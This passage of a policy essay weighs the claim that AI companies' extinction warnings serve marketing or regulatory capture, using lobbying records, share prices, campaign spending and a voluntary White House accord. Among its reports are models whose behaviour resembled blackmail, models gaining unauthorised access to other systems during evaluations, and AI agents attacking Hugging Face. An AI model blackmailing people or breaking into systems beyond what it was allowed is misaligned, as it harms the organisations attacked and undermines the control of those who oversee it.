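4. Therefore they give the warnings, or make them louder, in order to attract money, customers and staff.

The last step needs evidence of its own, because a benefit doesn't by itself explain the warning that produced it.

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes the argument most directly. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) says that stories about "rogue" agents get AI companies into the news and impress potential investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental damage these companies do.

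Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Jacob Coxon had given an assurance that the warnings were no marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that they can be alarming and advertise the product at the same time. He argues that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, investors need to believe that the most valuable companies in history are selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He thinks the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not".

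Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. He argues that the belief itself justifies the business, because people who think AI is dangerous can tell themselves that they had better build it before someone less careful does. He also thinks the belief is wrong. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and engineers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regularities in its output. He argues that people who predict extinction treat these descriptions as inner causes that can generate new aims, such as staying switched on. This second argument is about whether the danger is real, and it would matter just as much if nobody were selling anything. A believer can reply that AI could be dangerous without inner goals. A chess program has no desires, but it still protects its king because that is part of winning.

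The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in how people came to believe the companies. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and a public culture poorly equipped to question technologists. In Ball's view, the industry's leaders cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and they now seem to believe it themselves. On this account, the warnings are closer to motivated reasoning than to salesmanship, because the idea that only a genius could build something so dangerous flatters the people who give them.

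The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, has the fullest list of incentives. Ng thinks fear of AI can pay in five ways:

- Companies that train large models can use it to push for rules that burden their competitors, including those who release open models.
- Entrepreneurs can use it to excite investors, since a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot".
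- It is a cheap way for a person or a company to get attention.
- It lets a company or a legislator play the saviour.
- It can create demand for firms that help AI developers comply with new rules.

Only the second of these is the investment argument, and Ng attributes it to "a few" entrepreneurs. He also describes how people could become alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets praise or attention for it, and makes a stronger one next time. After a while it becomes embarrassing to back down. Ng adds that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do instead. He openly declares his own strong support for open-source AI, which safety rules might restrict.

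### Whether danger sells

The first step of the argument is mostly right, since anything that could overpower humanity would have to be very capable. But the main extinction warning is that developers might lose control of their systems, and an uncontrollable system is worth less to a bank or a hospital than a slightly weaker one that follows instructions. Arms makers do advertise how deadly their weapons are, but they also promise that the customer will control them.

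In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that nothing could be done while less cautious carmakers existed. He calls the AI companies' version of this "doom trolling", and his immediate target was an Anthropic report on AI systems that build their successors. The comparison makes the warnings look absurd, but it also unintentionally makes them look like terrible advertising, because Ford would sell fewer trucks if it published such a report.

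Companies in other industries have usually kept quiet when they discovered a danger in their products. One of Newport's readers mentioned the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide it. Another replied that AI companies publicize the danger for the same reason, to raise the value of their shares. If so, critics have to explain why publicizing a danger would help AI companies when hiding one helped oil companies. Their best answer is that oil was already useful to everyone in the 1970s, whereas much of an AI company's value depends on what its product might do later. An investor betting on that future may care more about how powerful the technology could become than about whether it is pleasant.

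This makes the argument more plausible for investors than for customers, and the companies' advertising supports that distinction. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. If the companies believed that fear sold subscriptions, their advertisements would probably use it.

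Even investors may be drawn by a more ordinary promise. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says AI companies tell investors that an AI will do a worker's job, the boss will fire the worker, and the boss and the AI company will split the saved salary. Doctorow is as hostile to the industry as Marx is, but the pitch he describes doesn't involve extinction.

The warnings may help a company recruit people who share its fear of AI, and Anthropic has attracted many of them. But the same people may later resign publicly. Merchant notes that two more AI employees quit within days of Coxon.

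### Who warned, and when

The oldest reply to the sales-pitch argument is that people worried about extinction from AI before today's AI companies existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concern goes back decades and he had been in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate "to hype up their product or something". He thinks most of them want to make a great deal of money but are also frightened of what they are building, and that they want someone to stop the race but wrongly assume nobody can.

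Merchant, who rejects the extinction story, agrees about the chronology. Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A few months later he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

This refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, but the fourth step could still be true. Companies could be giving or amplifying the warnings for commercial reasons even though the fear already existed.

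For most of the boom, the other technology companies with the most money at stake played down the fear of extinction. If that fear were good for business, they should have been spreading it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most large models run on, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Midway through that rise, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

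One exception was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Bill Gates also signed, though he no longer held a formal role at the company. The general pattern is still strong evidence against the view that warning of extinction is an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence against the view that it is Anthropic's strategy. Volvo built its reputation on safety while most carmakers advertised other things, so a message can help one company sell its products even if most of its competitors don't use it. A young company with one product may need such a message even if Meta, which earns billions from advertising, does not.

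The critics' best evidence about timing is that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points this out and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". The article argues that investors hear an opportunity when Amodei calls the technology the most consequential in history, and an advantage over competitors when he presents Anthropic as the responsible company. It adds that his remarks about China make the investment feel patriotic.

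The reading of the essay is shrewd, but the seventeen-day gap is weak evidence. Deals of this size usually take longer than that to arrange, so the investors had probably decided before the essay appeared, though Amodei could still have timed it to help close the deal. Anthropic was also raising money for much of 2026, so almost anything he published that year would have come shortly before an investment. The New Republic itself reports that the company was looking for tens of billions more in the summer, and the public share sale followed in November.

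Dario Amodei's most hopeful essay is harder to reconcile with the argument. "Machines of Loving Grace", a long account of how well things could go with AI, came out in October 2024, when Anthropic was also seeking investment. If warnings of doom were what attracted investors, a hopeful essay about curing diseases was a strange choice at that time. A critic can answer that hopeful and frightening essays both advertise AI's power, since a machine that might cure most diseases is as impressive as one that might kill everyone. That is true, but if hopeful predictions attract investors just as well, the wish to attract them can't explain why anyone would choose to make frightening ones.

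Altman's record is harder to interpret. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. He may have used the fear while it helped a small non-profit attract money and talent, then dropped it once safety became an obstacle to profit. But he became more cheerful when OpenAI needed far more money than before, and if the warnings were a sales pitch, he should have sounded more alarmed then. He sounded worried again in September 2026, on the same day he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year.

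### What the stock market did

On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei, Altman and others had called for a slowdown, the Nasdaq closed 0.6% lower, and the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron lost 3.4% and 5.3% (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). But Alphabet, Google's parent, was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

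Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI progress slows, the big technology companies can stop building data centres and rely on the ones they have, which helps their cash flow but hurts the firms that sell them chips. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would mainly help Meta and other rivals catch up.

The 3.4% fall in Nvidia's shares in a day is only weak evidence against the sales-pitch argument, even though a successful advertisement for AI should not have caused it. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts had been public since the previous Tuesday, and only the prospect of less spending was new by Monday. Oil had also passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Most importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI had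 no publicly traded shares in September, so nobody could see how the warnings affected the price of the two companies at the centre of the affair.

The prices do suggest another way a company might profit. If Luria is right, a slowdown would benefit Alphabet by lowering its costs, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. A suspicious reader could see a financial motive in that endorsement, but this would be a different theory, in which the companies want to spend less rather than raise more money.

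### The prospectus and the share sale

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus for investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that risk factors fill more than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, about a third of the filing. These risk factors, which Mills calls the wildest in the history of share sales, include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models whose behaviour has resembled blackmail, and the possibility that capabilities will advance faster than the company can develop matching safety measures. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

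The prospectus warnings are a poor example of advertising, though. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders may sue if it leaves out a serious risk. The wording is also much milder than Hubinger's. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic states that "concerns have been raised", by its own people and by others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers did not take appropriate precautions. A lawyer trying to protect the company would write much the same sentence whether or not the executives feared extinction, so it doesn't show that they are sincere either.

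In a post that Direct Message News reproduces, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public that recursive self-improvement could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that the same process is their "competitive advantage". Tegmark campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so his account of what the company tells investors in private needs confirmation. If it is accurate, it reflects badly on Anthropic, but it also weakens the sales-pitch argument, because the company would be attracting investors with its speed and giving the warning to everyone else.

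Investors bought the shares anyway. After a strong opening, the price closed the first day at $97.17, still 17% above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, so demand for Anthropic was stronger than for most shares. This doesn't prove that warnings of doom attract investors, as Ball and Marx might argue, because we can't know how the shares would have sold that week if Anthropic had kept quiet in September. Demand for large technology offerings was already strong, with SpaceX raising $75 billion in June, according to CBS News.

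### What the warnings cost

The warnings may have helped sales, but they also caused the companies trouble, which is a reason to doubt that marketing was their purpose. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wrote to Amodei after the prospectus came out, arguing that such risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become entangled with public markets. Just before the shares began trading, she called on the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect investors. David Sacks had wanted the share sale paused until someone investigated Coxon's claims. Bernie Sanders used the developers' own admissions to argue for a ban on superintelligence, and Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

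Merchant even hopes that fear of extinction will strengthen the popular movement against big technology companies, although he considers the fear mistaken. Parts of the left have gone further and accepted the danger. Eight days before Seymour's article, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the same magazine that AI poses existential risks and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) is mainly about how to do that. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Even if the warnings work as advertising, they have also led socialist magazines to publish calls for regulating the companies.

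The legal costs may turn out to be larger. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by building AI models without safeguards, and that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. OpenAI has warned for years that its technology could escape control, so it will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But the suit concerns an attack that really happened, on another company that knew about it, and OpenAI might have faced the same suit even if Altman had never mentioned extinction.

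### Helping sales and meaning to

The claim that extinction warnings help sales is plausible for some investors and recruits, doubtful for ordinary customers, and unproven overall. The more careful critics don't make the further claim that companies give the warnings in order to help sales. Serazio leaves the companies' intentions open, Seymour grants good faith, and Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth.

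Newport argued that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and do everything possible to stop the other laboratories too. If they don't believe them, he said, they are making millions of people anxious for the benefit of a few shareholders. But someone who sincerely fears AI may keep developing it for the reason Coxon gave, that a competitor will move faster if they stop. That reasoning may be bad, and it is certainly convenient for the developer, but it isn't a marketing trick.

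By September Newport himself had moved away from the commercial explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous kind of agent, which runs for days without supervision and has hacking tools, with almost no effect on projected revenue. He concludes that the companies are "acting outside market interest" and guesses that the real motive is a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. He may be wrong about the revenue, since agents that can work alone for days are a large part of what the companies hope to sell. But he can't easily argue both that the companies promote this belief to help their business and that they endanger their business because they hold it.

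The sales-pitch argument is most defensible when it doesn't assume a conspiracy. Founders who talk about AI in terms of salvation and catastrophe may raise money more easily than founders who promise more ordinary products, so after some years most of the industry's leaders will be people who sincerely talk that way. Ng's account of praise and escalation could have the same result within a single career. Testing this would require comparing founders who warned of catastrophe with similar founders who did not, to see who got funded.

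Evidence of deliberate salesmanship would be something such as an email about which warnings investors liked, or a plan to release a frightening report before a funding round. None of these critics has produced such a document. The California case might uncover one, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages.

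## The argument that extinction warnings win companies favourable rules

A company's extinction warnings might influence legislators as well as investors, and so win it rules that suit it. Critics call this regulatory capture. David Sacks and Timnit Gebru both used the phrase in autumn 2026, but they meant nearly opposite things by it. Sacks suspects the companies of wanting strict rules that would hurt their rivals, while Gebru thinks they want to escape binding rules altogether.

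### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines regulatory capture as the process that turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, even a company that lobbied for a strict and sensible law on itself would be engaged in capture. Critics therefore need the narrower definition, but applying it requires a view of what the public interest is. If AI might kill everyone, a costly licensing system could be in the public interest even if it also enriched the few companies able to get a licence.

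Regulatory capture is a process that "need not be a corrupt one", according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less about it than the companies do. The officials then ask for advice from the people they are supposed to regulate.

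In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how self-interest and sincere conviction can produce a law together. Some American states made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor all day without competition. The laws also suited regulators because they were easy to administer. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, and was surprised that some businesses feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that industry often wants regulators to protect it from competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he recalled that economists and legal scholars had since applied the idea to subjects ranging from antitrust law to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

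Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" comparison to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It also fits AI imperfectly, because the original bootleggers didn't make the moral case in public, while an executive like Dario Amodei, who warns about AI himself, would have to be both Baptist and bootlegger.

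### Rules that keep competitors out

The argument that companies want strict rules depends on fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, security and lawyers. That is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and half of sales for one that sells $20 million. The large company might welcome the law because many of its smaller rivals would have to give up.

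Open-source developers have made this argument most forcefully. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor what people do with the copies or switch them off. A rule that makes developers answer for later misuse might stop them from publishing at all, which would hurt start-ups that build on free models even if the law exempted them. Andrew Ng has warned about this for years. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which LeCun was still mocking Amodei for having thought in 2019 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was too dangerous to release openly.

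These critics had interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models when LeCun made his accusation, and a law against open release would have ruined that strategy. A company can argue for light regulation out of self-interest as easily as for heavy regulation.

On the political right, the argument is often about power as well as profit. Mollie Hemingway, a conservative journalist, says the people behind the alarm want control after Donald Trump leaves office and want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (quoted in LaChance, 2026).

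The best evidence for this argument is Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when he proposed a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. But he also told the senators that the rules shouldn't burden small companies or open-source projects, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". If he had wanted licences to protect OpenAI from competition, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when it had more competitors.

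### Promises in place of laws

In Gebru's version of the charge, the companies want to supervise themselves. Gebru was interviewed in Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, two days after AI executives signed voluntary standards at the White House. Gebru said that they market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable the systems are, and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

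Five weeks later, Gebru said the "coded message" behind the warnings was that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). This could support either version of the charge. A government that believed the message might let only a few companies build advanced AI, or it might trust those companies to work without supervision.

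In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Talia Ringer (2026) connects the warnings to responsibility. Ringer argues that companies present their tools as so intelligent that the tools might destroy humanity "of their own volition", when the companies decide to build and test them. For example, people tend to describe the attack on Hugging Face as something OpenAI's agents did. The complaint about language is fair, but a dog's owner can be liable for a bite that nobody ordered, and a company that knew its agents might act on their own arguably had more reason to contain them.

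Many of these critics would rather use existing laws. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) makes that case from the left, and some Republicans are acting on it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI under product-liability law and opened a criminal investigation, according to The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*. If the warnings were meant to protect OpenAI from such suits, they haven't worked well so far.

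In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that obscures their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. He notes that they usually ask for national or even global rules, which are very hard to get, even though each company could immediately test its own models more strictly. Unlike Gebru, he would welcome vigorous self-regulation if legislators then made it law and added to it.

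Companies can also avoid regulation without mentioning extinction. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can try to place their handling of data outside the scope of existing law by using techniques such as encryption and synthetic data, which they present as protecting privacy and reducing bias.

### The tobacco comparison and the European Union

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives the fullest history of how talk of extinction might have weakened a law. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation in Berlin. He begins in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other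 industries copied them. He argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to possible future harm instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. In his view, this makes present harm look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control the technology.

Until 2023, according to Kayser-Bril, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the companies' executives planned this in secret, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how powerful the extinction story was and used it.

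The argument is partly right, since the voluntary rules existed and von der Leyen did praise them seconds after talking about extinction. But policymakers had already heard the idea that AI could cause extinction before 2023. The White House's main 2016 report on AI described a scenario in which machines leave humans "extinct at worst", although it concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

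The account also does not easily explain OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. OpenAI was therefore seeking lighter rules by playing down the danger of its products, much as a tobacco company would have done.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones. It also places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general models, and its preamble mentions the problem of keeping such models under human control. Worry about future danger seems to have added rules here without replacing others. The EU later weakened the Act. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, when European politicians were mostly worried about falling behind America and China. The amendment took effect in July 2026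 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay benefits the companies, but fear of extinction doesn't explain it well.

### What companies did when legislators wrote bills

If companies want strict rules to keep competitors out, those that warn about extinction should support strict bills. If they want to police themselves, they should oppose anything binding. Five measures give a fairly good test:

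- California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost over $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophes, and let the state sue them if they failed to and disaster followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it has no comparable liability for disasters.
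- New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has similar requirements.
- The EU AI Act applies to every company that sells AI in Europe. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general models can sign to show how they comply.
- Federal pre-emption would let Congress override the states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state regulation, with all but one Republican joining every Democrat, but the idea returned within months, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes.

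The table gives each company's main position while people were debating the measure.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Leading investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Opposed | Sought changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Opposed | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it |
| **SB 53** | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Endorsed | No public endorsement; trade groups it funds opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called the signed law a positive step | Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI laws were unconstitutional |
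| **RAISE Act** | Expressed support, but preferred a federal law | Expressed support, but preferred a federal law | No public endorsement | The AI Alliance, which it co-founded, campaigned against it | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |
| **EU AI Act** | Lobbied for lighter rules; signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied for lighter rules; signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code | Andreessen Horowitz criticised it |
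| **Federal pre-emption (2025)** | In favour | Against the ten-year ban; wanted a federal transparency law | In favour | In favour | Andreessen Horowitz in favour |

The argument that companies want rules to keep competitors out fits poorly with SB 1047, the toughest of the American bills. OpenAI and Google both opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the extinction statement. The $100 million threshold would also have exempted nearly all start-ups. The open-source objection was stronger, since a company that published a large model might have been held responsible for some of what others did with it. But legislators narrowed the bill so that developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company.

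The Nation (2024) reports that OpenAI told Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate them. Microsoft, which was officially neutral, expressed a similar preference. TechNet, a trade association, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. The magazine replied that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation. A company that supports only a law unlikely to pass can sound responsible without accepting new limits, which is close to Barrett's complaint about global rules.

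OpenAI's next proposal fits Gebru's charge even better. In March 2025 the company suggested that the federal government should shield AI companies from state laws if they joined a voluntary partnership with the government. Federal pre-emption of state laws can also come with binding duties, though. A draft federal bill from March 2026 would override most state laws but require annual outside audits of high-risk systems and impose a legal duty of care on chatbot developers, as The Fulcrum explains.

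Anthropic supported SB 53 early and opposed the ten-year ban, which most of its competitors wanted. But in 2024 it asked California to drop a planned new agency from SB 1047 and to limit penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The legislature largely agreed, so even the company most supportive of regulation weakened the strictest bill. Complying with SB 53 was also easy for Anthropic, which already published the kind of safety plan the law requires. It may like laws that force its rivals to copy it, but publishing a safety plan won't drive companies like Meta and Google out of business.

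The behaviour of the companies that want the lightest rules is evidence against both versions of the charge. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have fought state laws at least as hard as OpenAI has, but they argue that the danger is exaggerated. In 2024 IBM and its allies lobbied Congress for months against licences for advanced AI, and some members came to doubt that the models were so dangerous. If warning of extinction were the best way to avoid regulation, these companies would presumably have tried it.

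### Spending on elections

AI companies, executives and investors also gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs linked to the industry and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Separately, 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying between January and March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

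Using a tracker run by the writer Molly White, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats by the election. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent more than twice as much. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million.

Most of the AI money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its biggest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei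 gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Meta has two super PACs, one for California and one for other states, and Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes both as opponents of strict state rules.

The two networks spent most heavily on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, raised money from progressives and bought $250,000 of advertisements for Bores, Wimbish reported. Bores lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

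OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act six months before donations from its president, Brockman, helped defeat one of the law's authors. Brockman gave as an individual, so the donations aren't company policy, but they make it harder to believe that OpenAI's support was sincere. They are also poor evidence for Sacks's view that the industry wants heavy regulation. Only Public First was spending money to support stricter rules, and of the five largest American AI developers, only Anthropic is a major backer of the group.

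The spending didn't buy much. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October, and he thinks the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $34 million at its last filing before then, and that its network had routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this practice breaks federal disclosure rules. The network's largest bet on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost on election night. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

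### The White House accord

The executives' September warnings led within three weeks to a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a committee of each company's board to read the results. They also agreed to guard against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord, which he called "morally binding".

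This is the best evidence for Gebru's version of the charge. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, and nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco were delighted.

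But the warnings are probably not the best explanation for such weak terms. Trump had called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" two weeks earlier, and on the day of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology. Zuckerberg and Huang got the same terms as Amodei, though only Amodei warns of extinction. Without the warnings, this administration might well have asked the companies for nothing.

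On 23 September Altman and Amodei had also urged the United Nations Security Council to adopt international standards. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said there was plenty of reason to be cynical about them but he thought their fear was sincere, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026). A critic can reply that international standards take years to arrive. The accord does mention law, allowing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

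### Proposals to slow down

Amodei's September plan, unlike the accord, included limits on the rate of progress. Huang rejected the plan, as Slashdot reports. He said no new regulation was necessary and companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe. Barrett, who does want regulation, similarly thought Amodei should slow his own company down if he believed in slowing down.

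OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. This counts somewhat against the view that the companies only ask others to act, though delaying one product is much less than a slowdown.

An agreement between companies to improve their products more slowly would normally worry a competition regulator. It might save each company a great deal of money and keep the current leaders, including Anthropic, ahead. The rules could be designed to prevent this, for example by having a public body set the limits. But outsiders would need to be able to check that safety was the real reason for each limit.

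On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal, that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The idea of using it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

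Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity was a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

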